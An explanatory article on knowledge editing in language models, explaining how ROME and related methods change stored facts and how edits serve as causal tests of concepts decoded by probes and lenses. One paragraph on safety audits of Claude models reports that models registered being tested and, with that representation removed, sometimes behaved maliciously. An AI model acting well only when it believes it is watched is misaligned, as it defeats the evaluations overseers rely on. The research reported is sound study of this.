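# Knowledge editing as a causal test of whether decoded concepts influence a language model's predictions

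## How a language model recalls a fact, and what it means to decode or edit one

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing individual facts in a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. For example, a successful edit could make a model place Paris in Germany instead of France while leaving its other answers unchanged. Researchers also use edits as experiments on the model. They have several methods for reading concepts from a model's internal activations, but the model may not use those concepts when it answers. One way to find out is to change a concept and check whether the answer changes to match.

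A single prompt serves as the example throughout: "Paris is located in the country of". A competent model continues it with "France".

### From a prompt to a prediction

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The example prompt has about seven tokens, one for each word. Rarer names take more. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name splits into Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model). The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. With seven tokens and 32 layers, the example prompt produces 224 hidden states.

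A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives; it adds to it. For one token at layer l,

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where h is the hidden state, a is the contribution of the layer's attention and m is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they picture it as a shared channel from which every component takes its input and to which it adds its output.

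Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of many heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then brings over a weighted mixture of their contents. Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Many researchers treat the MLP as a key-value store, in which a pattern in the input (this is Paris) triggers a stored output (things that are true of Paris).

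After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In the example, only the hidden state at "of" enters this step, so whatever the model has stored about Paris must first reach "of" through attention.

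### The usual account of factual recall

Researchers who study recall usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Paris, is in the country of, France). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to predict the object. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at "Paris" are the same whether the sentence goes on to mention its country, its river or its mayor. Any recall at that token therefore happens before the model has processed the relation.

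There is good evidence that much of a model's factual recall happens in its MLP layers as it processes the subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran each of 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, an early model with 48 layers, first normally, then with random noise added to the subject's starting vectors, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong, and finally with the same noise but a single hidden state restored to its value from the normal run. The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one hidden state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, the MLP contributions mattered far more than attention (6.6 points at their peak, against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall stored properties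 of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Geva and colleagues then traced how information reaches the end of the prompt in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. When they blocked the final token from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. To see what information the subject's last token held, they converted its hidden state into the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and counted how many of these occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half. In GPT-2, switching off early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

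By the time the model predicts the country, the hidden state at "Paris" holds many attributes, and the model has to select one. In GPT-2, the eventual answer was the highest-scoring token in at least one attention update to the final token for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting an attribute rather than passing along the most prominent one.

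According to this account, early and middle MLPs in the example add attributes, including France, to the state at "Paris". The relation reaches the state at "of". Attention heads in later layers then use the relation to extract France from the state at "Paris". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still presents a version of this as the canonical picture, with the refinement that several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the final token, add up to the answer.

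Newer experiments are consistent with this outline but complicate it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's hidden state at successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to find the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the usual account that the attribute is ready early. But retrieving it took several layers, often with gaps between them, and in over 80% of cases the search found a different, deeper set of layers that could also retrieve it. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", though they say they do not know whether a model uses the deeper paths in an ordinary run.

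Some facts do not fit the triple because they change over time. For example, the right completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is different for 2010 and 2020. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the year influences the answer along two parallel routes in four open models. It changes the hidden state at the subject's last token, and information about the year also reaches the final token directly. Both routes were active for most prompts. Editing only the subject's hidden state therefore leaves the direct route untouched.

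### Reading a concept out of a hidden state

A decoding method is any procedure that takes a hidden state and returns a concept. One of the simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. To build one for countries, the researcher collects hidden states for many city names, labels each with its country, and fits a bias b and a list of weights w for every country, so that the score

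b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

is highest for the right one, where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the hidden state. Popovič and Färber trained probes of this form on the outputs of attention heads to tell relations apart, and reached about 91% accuracy when choosing among five. They warn that an analysis of such a probe explains the probe's decision and not the model's own computation. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group, makes a similar point in its teaching material, and adds that a probe only works for labels the researcher has chosen beforehand.

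The probe's weights for France form a vector in the same space as the hidden states. A concept direction is a vector that researchers take to stand for one concept. Concept directions can also be found without a probe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, computes the direction for a concept such as France by taking the hidden state just before the model responds to "Tell me about France" and subtracting the average hidden state for 100 other concepts.

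The logit lens needs no training: it applies the model's own unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If "France" tops the list at the token "of" several layers before the end, the lens has decoded France there. The method assumes that all layers represent concepts in the same coordinates, which is roughly true in late layers but not in early ones. The Jacobian lens, the main tool of the Claude experiments, corrects for this. It estimates how a small change to a hidden state at a given layer affects what the model goes on to output, averaged over a thousand prompts, and so gives one direction per vocabulary token at every layer.

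### Weight edits and activation edits

A weight edit changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training and used for every prompt, and the change lasts until someone reverses it. The best-known kind, the rank-one edit, overwrites a single association in one MLP matrix. The counterfactual object is the new answer the edit is meant to produce, which is Germany in the example. The edit success rate is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the original one. Researchers also check specificity, which is whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged. After an edit that places Paris in Germany, the model should still place Lyon in France.

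An activation edit changes a model's hidden states during a single run but not its parameters, so it doesn't affect later runs. The experimenter can add a multiple of a concept direction to the hidden state (steering), remove the state's component along that direction (ablation), exchange its components along two directions (a swap), or replace the whole state with one from a run on another prompt (patching).

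We can't tell much about how a model arrived at a new answer from the answer alone. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" and used the logit lens to track its predictions across layers. Originally, the first token connected with South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39. After a weight edit at layer 17, the model answered "Germany" as intended, but "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. Benz and colleagues offer this single example as an illustration, but in it the edited answer plainly did not develop across the layers the way the original had.

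### The test in four steps

The causal test of a decoded concept goes as follows, with Paris as the case.

1. Decode a concept. A probe or lens finds France in the hidden state at "Paris".
2. Predict what changing it should do. If the model uses this representation to answer, replacing France with Germany should make "Germany" the most probable next token. It should also turn the local language into German, and leave alone whatever does not depend on the country.
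3. Make the change, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Compare the result with the prediction, and with a random control: an edit of the same size along a random direction, or at a random location.

The control is needed because any large enough disturbance will disrupt a model's predictions. If the probability of "France" falls after the edit, the edit may have removed the concept or merely damaged the model. A rise in the probability of "Germany" that random edits do not produce is much harder to attribute to damage. For the same reason, the experimenter should commit to a specific prediction before looking at the result.

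In an exemplary experiment, Niwa and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the year and copied the state at the subject's last token from one run into the other. If that state carried no information about the year, copying it should change nothing. If it was specific to the year, the answer for the copied year should become more likely, the answer for the prompt's own year should become less likely, and answers for other years should hardly change. All four models showed the second pattern. As a check, they tried a general shift towards the year, estimated from other subjects, which reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. In a separate experiment, they disabled the attention heads most sensitive to the relation and, as a control, disabled random heads from the same layers with matching contributions.

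A single edit can also be tested on several questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that swapped the Jacobian-lens directions for France and China in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. The same swap produced China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when the swap was applied at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present before the swap, as with numbers. The effect is real but inconsistent, and a failed swap does not show that the model ignores the concept, since the direction may be a poor match for the representation the model uses.

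Most of a concept's representation may have little effect on the model's output. The same experimenters asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and then tried to change which one it named. They split each concept direction into the part that lens directions could express and the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, and scaled both to the same magnitude. Swapping along the first part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

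### Relying on decoded concepts

These tests matter because a decoded concept may not explain what the model did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example. The model received a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates in four different tasks, so the lens output alone could not distinguish the tasks. When the experimenters swapped the decoded Spanish concept for French, the model named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still spot an inserted French sentence. For these two tasks, it must have had the language available in a form other than the one the lens decoded.

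The stakes are higher in safety audits. During tests of Claude models, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had registered the situation as a test. An auditor would then want to know whether the model behaved well because of that. The words alone are not enough to tell, because a model might register a test and behave the same way regardless. When the researchers removed these representations, the model in some cases showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before.

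## How editing a fact in the weights changes the model's answers

The best-known method for rank-one edits is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng and colleagues developed it to test their account of recall, in which an MLP in the middle layers stores what the model has learned about a subject. If that is right, rewriting one entry in that MLP should change one fact and leave the rest alone. Several later methods build on ROME, and researchers still use it as a standard case for studying what edits do inside a model.

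### The MLP as a store of keys and values

When an MLP is viewed as a key-value store, the key is the vector k that the first matrix and the nonlinear function produce. ROME changes only the second matrix, W, which turns this key into the value v = Wk.

One matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the matching values are the columns of V, we want WK to equal V. When there are more pairs than entries in a key, usually no W fits them all exactly, so the natural choice is the W with the smallest total squared error. ROME treats the trained model's W as this solution. This is a working assumption, because W came from training on text, not from solving this equation.

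An edit has to make the matrix return a new value v* for the key k*, while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. In symbols, the task is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*,

and the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and C = KKᵀ summarises how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value we want and the value W returns now. The denominator is a single number, and it makes the gap close exactly:

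Ŵk* = Wk* + Λ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*) = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*.

The added term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so each of its columns is a multiple of Λ. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key k, the output changes by

s × (v* − Wk*), where s = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Every key therefore receives the same change, scaled by a factor s that depends on the key. The factor is 1 for k*, 0 for a key that has no overlap with k*, and often between 0 and 1 for a key that resembles k*.

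### Moving Paris to Germany

To find k*, the experimenter runs short texts ending in "Paris" through the model and records the key at each text's last token. The key varies a little with the words before "Paris", so ROME averages the keys over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, which the model generates.

Finding v* takes a search. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, puts a trial vector z in place of the MLP's output at "Paris", and adjusts z to minimise

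−log P("Germany" | "Paris is located in the country of") + D.

The first term falls as "Germany" becomes more probable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the model's predicted probabilities for "Paris is a" differ with and without z. It discourages vectors that would make the model treat Paris as something other than a city. In this search, z only has to lead to the word "Germany", so it need not resemble the vector the model would use for a city it had learned was in Germany.

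The last step is to put k* and v* into the formula and overwrite W in one middle layer, which Meng and colleagues chose based on their noise-and-restore experiments. For this key, the edited matrix permanently produces the same MLP output that an activation edit could insert during a single run.

### A worked case

An example with two-entry keys can show how an edit spreads, although keys in real models have thousands of entries. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Before the edit, W returns (1, 0) for k*. The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and adding it to the identity gives a Ŵ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

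| Key | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (−0.6, 0.6) |

The edit works for the subject and leaves the output for the key at right angles to it unchanged. But (0.6, 0.8) has a component of 0.6 along k*, so its output receives 60% of the change. If (1, 0) were Paris and (0.6, 0.8) were Lyon, the edit would also shift the model's output for Lyon more than halfway to Germany.

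In a real model, C is not the identity, and it redistributes this damage. Suppose the sample of text contained the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. C would then have rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and s for the frequent key would fall from 0.6 to about 0.09. But the key (0, 1) would now have an s of about −0.64 and would move by (0.64, −0.64). The formula limits changes to keys that are common in text by allowing larger changes to rare ones. An experimenter who checks specificity only on famous cities might therefore miss the damage.

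### MEMIT and in-context editing

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, can insert many facts together and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. The change at each layer is smaller than a ROME edit, and the changes add up. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts at once, changing layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL and layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3.2 3B.

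In-context editing leaves the parameters unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt, as in "Paris is in Germany. Paris is located in the country of". The model can then copy the answer from the earlier sentence through attention. The edit lasts only as long as the sentence remains in the prompt, and it reveals little about where the model stores the original fact. In-context editing is useful mainly as a rough benchmark of how well a model can reason from a new fact stated in the prompt.

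### Scoring an edit

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to score edits. It contains 21,919 false statements to which models initially give low probability. They used false statements because a model may already have partly learned a true one, which would make the edit seem more effective than it is. Three scores from this work have become standard.

- The rewrite score, which they call efficacy, is the edit success rate on the prompt used for the edit.
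- The paraphrase score is the same rate on rewordings of that prompt.
- The neighbourhood score measures specificity. It is the share of prompts about nearby subjects, such as Lyon, on which the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

The results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records show why one score is not enough to evaluate an edit. Fine-tuning here trains one layer further on the new statement. Constrained fine-tuning also limits how much each weight can change, and MEND uses a separate network to predict the weight change.

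| Editor | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

All four editors achieve near-perfect rewrite scores but differ widely on the other measures. Fine-tuning also changes the answer for most neighbours, while constrained fine-tuning often fails when the prompt is reworded. ROME's neighbourhood score is less than three points below the unedited model's. ROME does about as well in GPT-J, scoring 99.9% on rewrites, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours.

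The rewrite score is weak evidence about how a model stores facts. ROME's search for v* maximises the probability of the new answer on the edited prompt, so a score near 100% mostly shows that the search worked. The search doesn't use the paraphrases, so they are a better test. On paraphrases, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 62.7 percentage points on average, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompt.

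The choice of neighbours also matters. On zsRE, an earlier benchmark that checks an unrelated fact, every editor scored between 23% and 25%, as did the unedited model. We would expect this from the worked case, since an unrelated subject's key barely overlaps with k*.

An edit can score well on all three tests and still damage the model more generally. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and one edit raised it above 21 million. The fluency measure in the original experiments had hardly changed. The damage depends on the model and the editing method. A ROME edit raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 only from 9.46 to 9.59, and MEMIT left that of GPT-2 XL at 17.9.

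### Ripple effects

An edit can pass all these tests and still leave the model's answers inconsistent with each other. If Paris were in Germany, the main language of its country would be German, and a list of German cities would include Paris. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, a term associated with *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024).

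Editing one fact also changes some related answers. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to encode the false claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit evidently affected more than the sentence used to make it. However, the model made up these details, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible facts without evidence.

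Edits also work in only one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in another city does not change how it completes a prompt that names that city and asks for a landmark. ROME stores the new value under the subject's key, and a prompt that never mentions the subject does not produce that key, so changing both directions takes two edits.

The gap is clearest in questions that require more than one step. *STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested ROME on questions that combine the edited fact with something else the model should know. In the Paris example, such a question might ask for the main language of the country where Paris is. The share of correct answers, called portability, was 32.4% in GPT-J, and 42.8% and 45.4% in the newer Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, although the rewrite score was at least 99.8% in all three. Some of the shortfall may reflect a general weakness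 at multi-step questions, which would also lower scores on questions about unedited facts.

Existing editing methods also did poorly in *RelEdit* (2025), where Niu, Peng and colleagues edited the definitions of concepts and then asked questions about related concepts and instances. The best scores came from a simple in-context method that stores the edited definitions in an external memory and adds them to the prompt. Models evidently reason better from a new definition in the prompt than from one edited into the weights, so the editing methods' poor results aren't simply due to the model being unable to draw the inference.

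A failed ripple is therefore hard to interpret as a test of decoded concepts. Suppose a probe finds Germany at "Paris" after the edit, and the model answers "Germany" but still gives French as the language. The probe may have found a concept that the model doesn't use for questions about language. Or the edit may have produced something that leads to the word "Germany" without the other effects of a normal representation of Germany.

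### Whether the old fact survives

The ROME formula shows in part whether an edit replaces a fact or merely covers it. For the exact key k*, the edited matrix returns v* and nothing of the old value, so the replacement is complete at that layer. But k* is an average, and the subject produces a slightly different key in a new context. Other layers may also hold the fact. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often retrieve the same fact through more than one set of layers, and an edit to one matrix leaves most of those layers unchanged.

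In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old one when certain text comes before it. They tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, using three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing the original fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

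On Llama 3 8B, ROME-edited models returned to the old answer in 55% of cases with the Wikipedia summary, 62% with the repetition and 38% with the question. The figures for AlphaEdit, a more recent editor, were 73%, 68% and 35%. Both editors had rewrite scores of 100% on the same cases. Xie and colleagues included only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer, so these percentages don't estimate how often edits fail in general. The results show that reversion is common among susceptible facts and that newer editors have not solved it.

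It is less clear that the old answer comes from memory, because all three prefixes contain it and the model could be copying it from the prompt. Two of the internal measurements are compatible with copying. At the subject's last token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers, even with the prefix in place. It overtook the new answer only at the final token in later layers, where attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt. Switching off the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer lowered its probability in ROME-edited Llama 3 8B from 57% to 36%, but the new answer's probability rose only from 16% to 21%. A prefix containing a third answer that was never true of the subject could help separate memory from copying. If the model gave that answer as readily as the old one, the prefix would explain most of the old answer's return.

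An edit that works on a bare prompt may fail when a paragraph of context precedes the prompt. A decoded concept could then appear to control the answer in one setting but not the other, so experimenters need to check the edit in the same contexts where they test the concept.

### How an edited fact develops across layers

Researchers who experiment on edited models often assume that an edited fact works like any other fact. Jeong and colleagues tested this by comparing edited facts with facts that have the same answer but were learned in training. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to London, for instance, they compared it with facts such as the Thames flowing through London. They used the logit lens to track the answer's probability at each layer, over 1,000 cases from CounterFact.

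For ordinary facts, the answer's probability rose gradually from layer to layer. For edited facts, it rose sharply in the middle layers and soon levelled off. The single Elon Musk example in *KnowledgeDebugger* had suggested this pattern, which now appears in an average over many edits. When Jeong and colleagues projected the hidden states into three dimensions, the edited fact's path separated from those of the ordinary facts from the middle layers onwards. They conclude that an edit triggers the target word directly and bypasses the model's usual process.

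I would expect some of this difference even without a separate process, because ROME pushes the probability of the new answer close to 1, and the model gives few ordinary facts a probability that high. Comparing edited and ordinary facts with equal final probabilities would be more informative.

Their remedy, STEAM, offers a rough check of the idea. It is a variant of ROME that adds a term to the search for v*, rewarding hidden states in layers 13 to 17 for pointing in the same direction as the average state for ordinary facts with the same answer. The edited facts then followed a path closer to the ordinary ones, and portability rose in every model, but only by between 2.0 and 5.7 percentage points. Either the separate path accounts for only part of the failure to ripple, or STEAM corrects only part of the separation.

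An edited fact is therefore a doubtful substitute for a natural one. A probe trained on ordinary facts may decode an edited model's hidden states incorrectly, because edited facts occupy a region that the training data did not cover. And if a lens shows "Germany" several layers earlier than it shows the answers to ordinary questions, the early appearance may result from the edit rather than from how the model recalls countries.

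### Undoing an edit

Another way to find out whether an old fact survives an edit is to remove the edit and see what the model answers. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, without access to the original weights or any information about the edited fact. They aimed to defend against malicious edits, but their results also bear on how an edit is stored in the weights.

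They first showed that they could recover the new answer from the edited weights alone. They gave a model five meaningless tokens as input, inserted an edited matrix, and trained other weights in the same layer until the model output the new answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method identified the new answer for ROME edits outside its training data in 99% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 96% in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B. On relations absent from the training data, it was still right at least 87% of the time. A decoder that finds Germany in an edited model may therefore be detecting the strong trace of the edit, even if the model is not recalling anything about Paris.

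To reverse edits, they used singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

A ROME update is itself a large rank-one matrix, so it should appear among the first few terms. In GPT-2 XL, the first term pointed in almost the same direction as the update (cosine similarity 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms. In tests with 310 edits per model, Youssef and colleagues dropped the first few terms and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's.

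| Model | Terms dropped | Original output restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the edit was easier than recovering the original output. In one case, an edit had changed Llama 3's answer about the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. Reversing the edit changed the answer to the United States rather than back to Canada.

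Since Ŵ is W plus an update, subtracting the exact update always gives back the original model with all its facts, whether or not the old fact was still influencing the edited model. A successful reversal therefore shows only that the update remains a distinct addition, which someone can find and remove without knowing what it was. This is useful in experiments, because an experimenter can undo an edit and confirm that both the answer and the decoded concept return to what they were. With the original weights at hand, the reversal is exact.

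Holmov and colleagues asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits from ten relations. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros applied to the edited matrix, and each zero switches off the corresponding weight. Training favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, switched off few weights and kept the model's other predictions stable. If each edit relied on different weights, one mask could not reverse edits that were not in its training data.

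In GPT-2 XL, a mask that switched off 10% of the matrix reversed 82% of 1,700 unseen edits. Masking 10% of the weights reversed 79% in Llama 3.2 3B, and masking 15% reversed 68% in Qwen2.5 7B. Masks for MEMIT edits reversed between 70% and 78%. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations not used in training, though less well in Llama (59%) than in GPT-2 XL (77%). Reversal only required the old answer to become more probable than the new one, but in most cases the model's top prediction also matched the original.

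In GPT-2 XL, the mask brought back the old answer but left most of the edit in place. At the positions it switched off, the edit had changed the weights only about a tenth as much as it did on average. Holmov and colleagues explain this with what they call overattention. A ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal, and attention in later layers passed on far more of it than usual. The later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. With the mask in place, the surge in attention disappeared. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it, and they suggest that this is why edits fail to carry over to related facts.

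The old answer came back while most of the edit was still present, which is stronger evidence for suppression than a reversal alone. The link to ripple effects remains an inference, because their experiments measured reversal, not answers to related questions. They also claim that the mechanism is necessary for editing. When they applied the mask while ROME was inserting new facts, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This is a large drop, but more than a third of the edits still succeeded. They also compared the result with unmasked editing. A comparison with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from these particular weights and how much from disabling a tenth of the matrix.

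Weight edits can share a mechanism, so experiments that use them need an additional control. Suppose a ROME edit that places Paris in Germany changes a probe's output, the behaviour of some attention heads and the answer to a question about language. Some of these changes may occur after any ROME edit. To isolate the effect of choosing Germany, the experimenter can place Paris in Spain in a second copy of the model and edit an unrelated fact in a third. Changes that appear in all three copies are effects of editing, and only changes that depend on the inserted country are evidence about the concept.

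## Why a decoded concept may play no part in the answer

Even if a probe is never wrong about France, the model's answer may not depend on what the probe decodes. The probe's accuracy does not measure how much the concept influences the answer.

### Two quantities

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the vocabulary of causal inference to distinguish what a probe measures from what an edit measures. An estimand is the exact quantity a method targets. A probe's estimand is decodability, or how accurately a classifier can recover a concept from hidden states in ordinary runs. An edit's estimand is the intervention effect, or how much a chosen output, such as the probability of "France", changes when the experimenter changes the representation of the concept. The intervention class is the set of changes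 the experimenter considers, such as shifting the state along one direction. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

These questions belong to different rungs of the causal ladder described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is about correlation, the middle one about the effects of changing something, and the highest about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a layer's hidden states predict whether a model will refuse a request, so refusal is decodable there. But an earlier layer might hold another concept that influences both those states and the refusal. Changing the states and seeing more refusals would rule out this explanation for the prompts tested, but would not show that the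 experimenter had found the only mechanism.

### A hidden state with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (c, l). Both are 1 for a French city and −1 for a German one, so l always equals c. The layers after this one use only c, and the model answers "France" when c is positive and "Germany" when it is negative.

| Hidden state | Output of a probe on l | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
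| (1, 1), unedited | France | France |
| (1, −1), l edited | Germany | France |
| (−1, 1), c edited | France | Germany |

In ordinary runs, the probe on l is right 100% of the time. Editing l changes the probe's output but not the answer, while editing c does the reverse.

Giving the probe both numbers does not help, because it would compute w₁c + w₂l, which equals (w₁ + w₂)c in every ordinary run. Any weights with a positive sum are therefore equally accurate, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and even (−1, 2). Narrowing the choice of weights requires states such as (1, −1), which an edit can create but more ordinary runs cannot.

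In real models, there are several ways a probe can end up relying on something like l, or on something the model doesn't represent as a concept.

### The probe learns the task itself

A flexible enough probe can memorise which label goes with which word. This requires only that the hidden states preserve the word's identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to measure this memorisation. The task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. No rule connects the words to their labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

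Their main test was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

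Memorisation is a worse problem for countries than for parts of speech, because a city's country is the same in every sentence. A probe that memorised a list of cities and their countries would be right about every city on it. The simplest safeguard is to test the probe on cities that were not in its training data, where it can succeed only if the hidden states of cities in the same country have something in common.

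Selectivity is not a clean measure of how much a probe memorises. A control task assigns each word a fixed random label, and hidden states contain the word's identity, so a high control score can reflect the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a misleading ranking in which its own method scored 74.5% on a control task and so looked like the least selective method tested, although other experiments pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the hidden states instead. This measure penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule to reach its accuracy.

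### The probe picks up a correlated concept

Control tasks don't catch a probe that relies on a real concept other than the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that mostly detects which word is present and gets the category right as a by-product.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how well such a shortcut can work. They trained a probe on Pythia-410M, a small open model, to predict from the words before a verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe was 93% accurate. Always guessing the more common answer was 66.9% accurate, and a rule that used only the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate. That one word was therefore enough to get about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing.

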